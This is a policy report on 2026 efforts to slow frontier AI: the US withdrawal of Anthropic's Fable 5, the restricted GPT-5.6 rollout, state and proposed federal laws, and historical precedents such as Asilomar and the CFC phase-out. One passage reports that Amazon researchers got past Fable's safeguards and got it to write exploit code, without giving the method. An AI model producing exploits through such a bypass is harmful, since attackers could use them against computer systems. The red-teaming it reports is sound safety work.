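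Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January. An extension would be much harder to dismiss as a normal gap between training runs. If pretraining begins on time, outsiders will need to know what standard Anthropic set and whether its evaluators agree that it was met. Otherwise they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic went ahead because the safety work succeeded or because a competitor was catching up.

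## What laws and government orders have changed

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can take a frontier model off the market within hours, but no law in force in the United States or the European Union limits how fast a company may develop one. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks, then persuaded OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. These actions kept customers from using finished models but don't appear to have slowed training. Several proposals would slow development, but none had become law by December.

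### How a rule changes the choice

Suppose that Halden, the hypothetical lab, wants 60 days of extra tests before it uses each new model for research. If it waits alone, its rivals gain 60 days on it, but it keeps its place if a law makes every lab wait. The prospect of a law also makes going first less of a disadvantage, because a lab that starts waiting early loses ground only until its rivals have to wait too. Experts told Nolan in July that labs want government-backed rules for this reason. A law also doesn't require anyone to change their mind, since a chief executive who thinks the tests are pointless must still run them, provided that inspectors would notice if they were missing.

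Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so officials don't have to work out how fast development should go. Suppose Halden's new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Three more months of work would halve that chance, sparing the people at risk $50 million of damage on average, but would cost Halden $30 million in profit. If Halden won't have to pay for the damage, it releases the model now. If courts would make it pay in full, it waits. But if Halden has only $2 billion to pay with, waiting saves it just $10 million on average, so it releases the model now.

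### Fable 5's nineteen days off the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

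Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, the order withdrew a capability that customers could still get elsewhere, including from OpenAI.

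On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models, staff to help them and computing power for their tests.

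The Commerce Department used its power over exports to send an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives good reasons to doubt that this power extends to the use of a chatbot. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

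The government's best reply would be that foreign labs can extract some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the rules on showing technology to foreigners exempt software in the form that computers run. The letter also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made similar objections, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

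The order did not bar Anthropic from training its next model, and the company reported no halted training runs. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed some research by denying staff on work visas access to the company's best model, but it lasted less than three weeks, and staff who were citizens or permanent residents could keep working.

### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave around 20 companies access in a limited preview on 26 June (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). In a memo seen by The Information, Altman told staff that the government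 would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI launched the model fully on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

No statute backed the request. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in the order that rules out mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", but a White House official cited the same order and said, "No such permission is required or granted."

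That is hard to reconcile with the government vetting customers one by one, two weeks after it forced a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the emerging system "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who complained that it had no consistent rules.

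The government was stricter than OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell short of the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which would have allowed its release. But development continued. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, it said one of the models involved was an unreleased research system more capable than Sol.

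The two interventions also did not bind rival companies at the same time, which is the main advantage of a rule. Fable's competitors stayed on sale while it was unavailable. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to cooperate with officials. Anthropic, for example, had a stock-market listing to protect, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But such a company has much less reason to slow its research, which officials had left alone.

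### What the laws in force require

Legislatures have mostly required companies to write down their safety practices, follow them and report what goes wrong.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
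| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure models against theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

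Illinois has a frontier law too, which its sponsors rank with the California and New York laws as the three strongest in the country.

None of the laws in the table limits how fast companies may develop AI. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company may use a hundred times that much computation as long as it carries out the extra duties, though people sometimes mistake the threshold for a ceiling. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a company withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. This power over sales is much like the one the US government claimed in June, except that the EU's legislature granted it openly.

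The American sponsors evidently don't think their laws control the pace of AI development. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 September that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the labs to do the pacing themselves.

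There is little evidence that these laws have changed what labs do, partly because the largest labs already published frameworks and tested their models. California's law did add a legal requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. But a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the California law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It blamed competition, and the law may have played no part. Still, making promises enforceable gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

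A fine of $1 million is also too small to influence a decision about a frontier training run. The more useful parts of the California law may be its protection for employees who report catastrophic risks and its requirement that large developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house. Knowing what happens inside a lab would help officials write a limit later. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

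### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear safety rules. People who break the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the act calls "the corporate death penalty".

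The pause has a condition for ending but no date, so its length would depend on how fast the government can build an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. If the AI agency took as long and then needed several months to write rules, the pause would be longer than any pause a lab has considered.

The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. The ban would cover a system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this describes models already on sale. The sponsors would need a narrower definition, because a ban on future systems is much easier to defend than one that might remove products used by hundreds of millions of people.

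Sanders and Casar justify the pause partly with the labs' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Meta's statement that it would "stop development", and OpenAI's that it would "halt further development", if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. The two say that no company has taken meaningful steps to keep such promises. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training in the summer, but it shows how politicians can use voluntary promises to argue for a compulsory pause.

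Some current lab employees endorsed the bill under their own names. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. They took a greater risk than the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, because the bill would halt their employers' main work and their bosses had not endorsed it first.

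In a September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, ran the poll in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Support for most bills falls once opponents begin to advertise against them, but a 43-point lead could shrink a lot without disappearing.

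Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass with Republicans in control of Congress, and it had not become law by December. If it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A milder bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

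### Waiting periods and a cap on research computing

Amodei's requests to government have become stronger. In June he wanted mandatory tests for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By 30 November he was proposing a law based on five principles. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work on their premises. It would also control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to build better ones.

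He describes this as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so Congress has nothing to vote on yet. Terry (2026) wrote a day later, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

The first move came from California, where State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. The bill does contain speed limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, and that it has two main mechanisms, both due to start on 1 April 2027. The first is a waiting period like Amodei's. After last changing a model's weights, a company could sell the model, test it and use it for safety work, but would have to wait before using it to automate research. The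 second is a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may devote to frontier research.

The bill leaves both numbers blank, and its effect depends on them. If Halden has 100 units of computing power and uses 70 for research, a cap of 40% would immediately cut its research computing to 40 units, a drop of more than two fifths. But if Halden then doubled its chips, the same cap would allow 80 units, more than it used before the law. A cap on the share therefore slows research sharply at first, but the slowdown lasts only if chips are scarce or lawmakers keep lowering the percentage.

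Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they acknowledge its weaknesses. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since training methods keep improving, a new model just under that size could probably beat the older, larger models a lab would otherwise have to use while it waited. Labs could also let startups do some of the research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, but independent checks on the companies' reports would not begin until October 2028. They think the bill could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", presumably with those faults fixed.

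### The pacing framework and antitrust law

The state legislators' statement of 3 September calls on all frontier labs to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties would verify it. The statement includes no limits, no deadline and no penalty for labs that don't join. Nine days later, several lab leaders endorsed a slower pace, but the closest thing to a joint agreement they have signed since is the White House accord, which leaves the companies to police themselves.

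Another obstacle to the framework is the Sherman Act, the federal law that makes it a crime for competitors to agree to restrain trade. A pact to delay better products looks a lot like one. The companies could argue that racing is dangerous, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, who said that competing on price would endanger the public. The Court held that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Even an open offer, such as Halden's to postpone a training run if four named rivals did the same, could look to an enforcer like an invitation to collude. The state legislators can't remove this risk by issuing a statement.

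Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for doing nothing. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared safety standards and tests against any harm to competition, and companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them. If Congress imposed a limit, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt safety agreements, ideally with an official present to make sure the labs discuss training runs and not prices.

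### Washington, Beijing and the states

The administration's main argument, made by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, is that the US can't pause because China won't. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. On his first day back in office, he cancelled a rule that required companies to share safety tests with the government. But in June his officials held back the most capable models of two American companies because they feared that hostile foreigners would misuse them. They seem willing to delay a finished model to keep it from an adversary, but not to slow the development of new ones.

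Bessent's claim about China is a prediction that nobody has tested by making an offer. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with Mikhail Gorbachev. Training runs are harder to count than missiles. But Congress could write a limit that takes effect only once China adopts one that American inspectors can check, so American labs would lose nothing if China refused.

Beijing's position on slowing AI is mixed. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. This holds products back, mainly to control their output. In 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither policy limits training. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Amodei praised steps towards a hotline on which the two governments would report AI incidents to each other. The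 hotline would not slow AI development, but sharing these reports would make it easier for the governments to agree on what to prevent.

Federal resistance also threatens state laws. Congress can override, or preempt, them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. It would have more reason to challenge California's speed limits, since they would affect much more of the industry's work.

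### What companies ask for and what they resist

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of his executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model before its release, compared with 30 in the final order (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*). This is good evidence that industry pressure works, but not that any particular frontier lab applied it.

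Critics accuse the labs of privately opposing rules they publicly praise. Much of the evidence against OpenAI is public. Besides the lobbying against state audit rules that Alex Bores described, the company opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that prefers light federal rules to state ones and campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules instead, but that position puts no burden on the company until Congress is close to passing some. Support for a specific federal bill that requires outside audits would be much more convincing.

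Anthropic faces a similar charge. It says the government should be able to block unsafe models, yet it objected when the government blocked Fable. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The company replies that it wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", whereas the June letter gave no details of the danger. Its complaint was fair, but anyone who dislikes a decision can find fault with the procedure. The real test will be how Anthropic responds when a regulator with clear statutory powers blocks one of its models for stated reasons.

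### Capture and relocation

David Sacks has raised the danger of regulatory capture, and so has *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It warns that government vetting could let only a few models through. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on the board of Amazon, whose report led to the Fable ban.

The usual regulatory capture objection is that large companies welcome rules whose fixed costs would ruin small ones. That objection is weak against SB 27, which would exempt every company that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. California's existing law also imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Either law would cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than it would cost a startup.

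The objection is stronger when companies write the standards that officials will use to judge them. After the Fable ban, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. The companies know the subject best, but they all gain if the scale rates most failures as minor. Secret, case-by-case approval is also easy to abuse, because an official can favour one company without breaking any published rule. Open standards and independent testers would help with both problems. These problems are only weak arguments against a waiting period, which is the same number of days for everyone.

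Others object that labs would move. They could easily escape a state law that applied only to offices or data centres in that state. A law that covers any company selling to Californians is much harder to avoid, since a lab would have to give up those customers. A federal limit would be harder still to escape, because a lab that went abroad would need new data centres, visas for its staff and a supply of advanced chips, whose export the US controls.

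Europe's experience suggests that companies are more likely to withhold a product than to move their researchers. In 2024 Meta declined to release in the EU a model that handles both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation, but continued to develop it elsewhere. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries which saw the US government switch off a leading model now have a strong reason to build their own or buy from a less restrictive supplier. If enough of them did, even a rule that applied to every American lab would cover a smaller share of frontier AI development each year.

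## When scientists and companies have held back before

Scientists have stopped promising work because they feared where it might lead, and in 1974 they did so across a whole field without a law requiring it. But in the best-documented cases, they paused only a few kinds of experiment, for a year or less, and companies had little money at stake. The closest commercial parallel is DuPont, which agreed to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals fourteen years after the first warning, when a treaty was already about to halve the market for them.

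### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, called him to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting colleagues (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Within two years a newly isolated enzyme had made it easy to splice DNA from different species, so it was no longer enough for one lab to hold back.

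In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked researchers around the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger and that some worthwhile science would suffer. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of what the episode might teach people worried about AI, finds that the scientists kept the list short partly so that others would accept it.

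Many scientists protested the seven-month moratorium, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that it was "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume work under safety rules, with a few of the most dangerous experiments still forbidden. They were concerned for the public, but they had other motives too. Many wanted to regulate themselves before Congress did, and on the last evening a law professor frightened them by explaining what they might owe if their research hurt someone.

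The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH funded most of the research, so a university lab that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants. Companies followed them too. Grace attributes this to social pressure and commercial incentives, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies compelled them. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but Congress passed none.

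Some work went elsewhere because scientists and companies feared a patchwork of local rules. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his experiments to a more secure laboratory in New York State, and the new company Biogen put its first major lab in Geneva.

Nobody could have checked whether the moratorium was "universally observed". Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret bioweapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. They may have kept to the moratorium, but the other participants had no way to find out.

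The feared hazards never appeared, even after hundreds of millions of experiments. That made it easy to relax the rules, so nobody learned whether the field would have held back for longer. Grace doubts that it would have. Many participants badly wanted to continue, some believed science should never be constrained, and several leaders noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

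### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, tried to limit what physicists published without limiting their research. In January 1939 he learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and Germany might build a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep such results from the dictatorships. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he nearly succeeded that spring.

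Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first replied "Nuts!" In March he deferred to the majority of a group of three and asked a journal to hold back their results. A team in Washington and prominent British physicists promised to cooperate. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals to protect their claims to discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies.

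Frédéric Joliot, who led the French team, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group couldn't believe that everyone would keep to a pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. They also needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. A mistaken news release made things worse by suggesting that Americans had already announced the same finding. Joliot's refusal ended the scheme, much as one lab's distrust can end cooperation in the two-lab game. The paper his team published that April helped start official nuclear research in Britain and Germany.

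Self-censorship finally took hold in June 1940, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published about fission, without a government order. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of.

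This probably delayed Germany, but it didn't slow American research, which Szilard was urging the government to support. Similarly, an AI lab that stops publishing its methods or guards its model weights more closely may slow its rivals without slowing its own work.

Szilard also saw that secrecy would be hardest on young physicists who hadn't yet built reputations, and suggested a fund to top up their salaries. The government committee he wrote to left everything to the physicists.

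### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to suspend this kind of research for 60 days, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). They extended the pause to a year, but the two teams published their original studies in full during that time.

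When the researchers ended their moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses, Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that the NIH didn't fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for new American funding rules (CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). Both had made the same promise, but their funding determined who went first. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits.

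The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Accidents in federal laboratories prompted the pause, although none involved such experiments. The main funding department replaced the pause with new review rules in December 2017.

Those rules seem to have brought very little research under review. In seven years the department reviewed four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded part of a third and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create the kind of pathogen the rules covered. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not being reviewed.

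In July 2026 the government went further and banned all federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research," according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). This strict rule came fourteen years after the scientists' own pause, and it still works by withholding public money. Officials can't impose such limits on privately funded research without authority from Congress.

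### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to infect it. They asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for one, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards building one, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project to make a mirror cell.

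Of these cases, mirror life is the closest to what campaigners want from AI researchers, because the scientists gave up a goal without setting a date to resume it. The case helped inspire the walkout pledge proposed in May 2026. But the scientists stopped when a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and no business depended on one, and they could still study mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The request had no legal force, and it won't be properly tested until somebody can build the organism.

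Cobb argues that people must debate a technology before it is commercialized, and gives AI as an example of a debate that began too late. His view is too pessimistic, since companies have stopped selling profitable products after selling them for decades.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. It then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough.

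Regulation affected DuPont sooner. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont had been looking for substitutes, but cut back that research around 1980, when further rules began to look unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont announced its support for international limits, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

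DuPont's chief executive told US senators in early March 1988 that the science didn't justify stopping CFC production. On 15 March a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

Neither the treaty nor the outlook for substitutes changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence very likely did persuade DuPont. But the company had little left to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, the treaty was going to shrink that business anyway, and a full phase-out would send customers to the more expensive substitutes that DuPont hoped to sell. Its competitors faced the same limits. Earlier warnings had worked mainly by persuading governments, whose rules then changed what was profitable for DuPont.

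DuPont's promise had the same weakness as Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic concludes that AI can't be built safely. In both cases, the company judges the evidence itself. A frontier lab has no substitute to offer customers who want a more capable model, although it can keep selling them its existing one.

### How far the cases resemble AI

| Case | Who had to agree | Money at stake | Public funding | Checking compliance | Rival states |
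|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field of biologists | Little at first | Most of the research | Mostly trust | Secret Soviet weapons work |
| Nuclear secrecy | Labs in four countries | Hopes of nuclear power | Some | Easy, since papers either appear or don't | Approaching war with Germany |
| Bird flu | About 40 scientists, then US grant holders | Little | Most of the research | Grant reviews, with gaps | Minor |
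| Mirror life | A few dozen specialists | Little so far | Most of the research | Untested | Minor so far |
| CFCs | Chemical companies and governments | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | None needed | Production and trade figures | Manageable through trade rules |
| Frontier AI | A few American and Chinese labs | Most of the labs' value | Little | Hard | Intense |

Few organisations would have to agree to slow frontier AI. Grace quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small, and the number of companies that can train a frontier model is smaller still. But a biologist who agreed with Berg could choose not to run an experiment, while at a frontier lab executives decide what work is done and can give it to someone else if a researcher refuses.

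The analogy with Asilomar is weakest on money. Shortly before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to discover that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich. In AI the fortunes are already public, and much larger. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies, partly because so many of them involve economic self-interest.

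The NIH could restrain a university lab by refusing it a grant, but no public agency has that kind of power over OpenAI. The nearest equivalent is control over advanced chips, which every frontier lab needs and whose export the US government already licenses. Rationing chips at home would go further than refusing a grant, however, because the government would be withholding them from companies able to pay for them.

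Verification is harder in AI partly because it is harder to define what to avoid. Berg's group named two types of experiment, and a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was either type. AI researchers can't say in advance which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so any rule has to rely on a stand-in such as the amount of computation. CFCs were easier still to police because scientists could measure them in the air, while training runs are much easier to hide.

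Rivalry between states can encourage scientists to keep their work secret while discouraging them from stopping it. Fear of Germany led American physicists both to accept secrecy and to build the bomb. A lab worried about China has similar reasons to secure its models and keep training. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful example. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way, but the comparison is limited because no government believed CFCs would decide a war.

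The earlier pauses also had an easier goal. Biologists were able to agree on precautions within seven months because they already knew something about containing germs. No lab has solved alignment, so AI researchers might finish a seven-month pause without a safe way to resume.

### The attempts nobody remembers

These cases are famous partly because they had some effect. Szilard had proposed a similar secrecy pact to British physicists in 1935, but they showed little enthusiasm. Historians know about that failure only because of what he did later. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts at restraint by scientists succeeded, and people remember all 10 successes but only 5 of the failures. Two thirds of the remembered attempts would be successes, although the true success rate was 10%.

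Some successes go unnoticed too, because a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves little trace. Berg's decision in 1971 might be unknown if he hadn't gone on to lead the moratorium. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power, and concludes that such restraint is common. The list is good evidence against the idea that every profitable technology is inevitable. It can't show how often calls for restraint succeed, because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead despite them. To estimate that, a historian would have to collect every public call to halt a line of research over several decades and check whether anybody stopped after each one.

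## Changing minds or changing incentives: the arguments

People who want AI development to slow disagree about whether to persuade developers or change the law. Some favor persuasion because a few dozen people could slow frontier AI without waiting for a vote. Others reply that boards and rivals would replace whoever stopped. Much depends on how long a delay they want. The leading lab can delay development by a few weeks on its own. A delay of several months requires every American lab near the frontier to take part, so a single refusal can waste most of the effort, and a binding rule becomes much more valuable. A delay of years also requires China's participation.

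### Ten people worth convincing

In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders that the risk is a "massive deal, worth prioritizing" would produce "a decent slow-down", though she admits she has little evidence for this. She also thinks convincing people is easier than campaigners assume. In her view, many people already accept the argument but haven't acted on it, and they need help organising more than another argument. Grace had no trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago, and she suspects that the sceptics who can't be persuaded are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the debate. The persuasion experiments fit that suspicion, since newcomers changed their views more than experts did, but they also suggest that lab leaders may be harder to persuade than the public.

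Another reason to talk to developers is that they can act faster than lawmakers. OpenAI paused training twice in three months without asking anyone's permission, while no American bill that would slow development has become law. Lawmakers also depend unusually heavily on insiders. They can get climate advice from climatologists who have never worked for an oil company, but most people who have studied an unreleased frontier model work for the lab that trained it.

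Events since 2022 have partly tested Grace's guess, and the result is disappointing. The heads of several leading labs now say publicly that the danger is grave and the pace too fast, yet the delays so far are probably small. Grace could fairly reply that a leader who keeps racing isn't prioritizing the risk.

### How frightened a leader has to be

One of Grace's models helps explain why lab leaders who worry about AI keep building it. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, and a player who builds loses 1 point. If either builds, there is some chance that the AI destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 points. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes 10 points from the other. Grace sets the chance of destruction at 50%, so each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

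If the probability is below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, it should copy the other, and above 90% it should never build.

These payoffs are made up, as Grace stresses, and human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. If destruction costs each player 100, a player should already hold back at about 8%, provided the other does too. But the threshold for holding back alone stays at 90%. Once a rival builds, the danger exists anyway, and a player who abstains also loses out if the world survives. (This assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If it adds some, the threshold is lower.)

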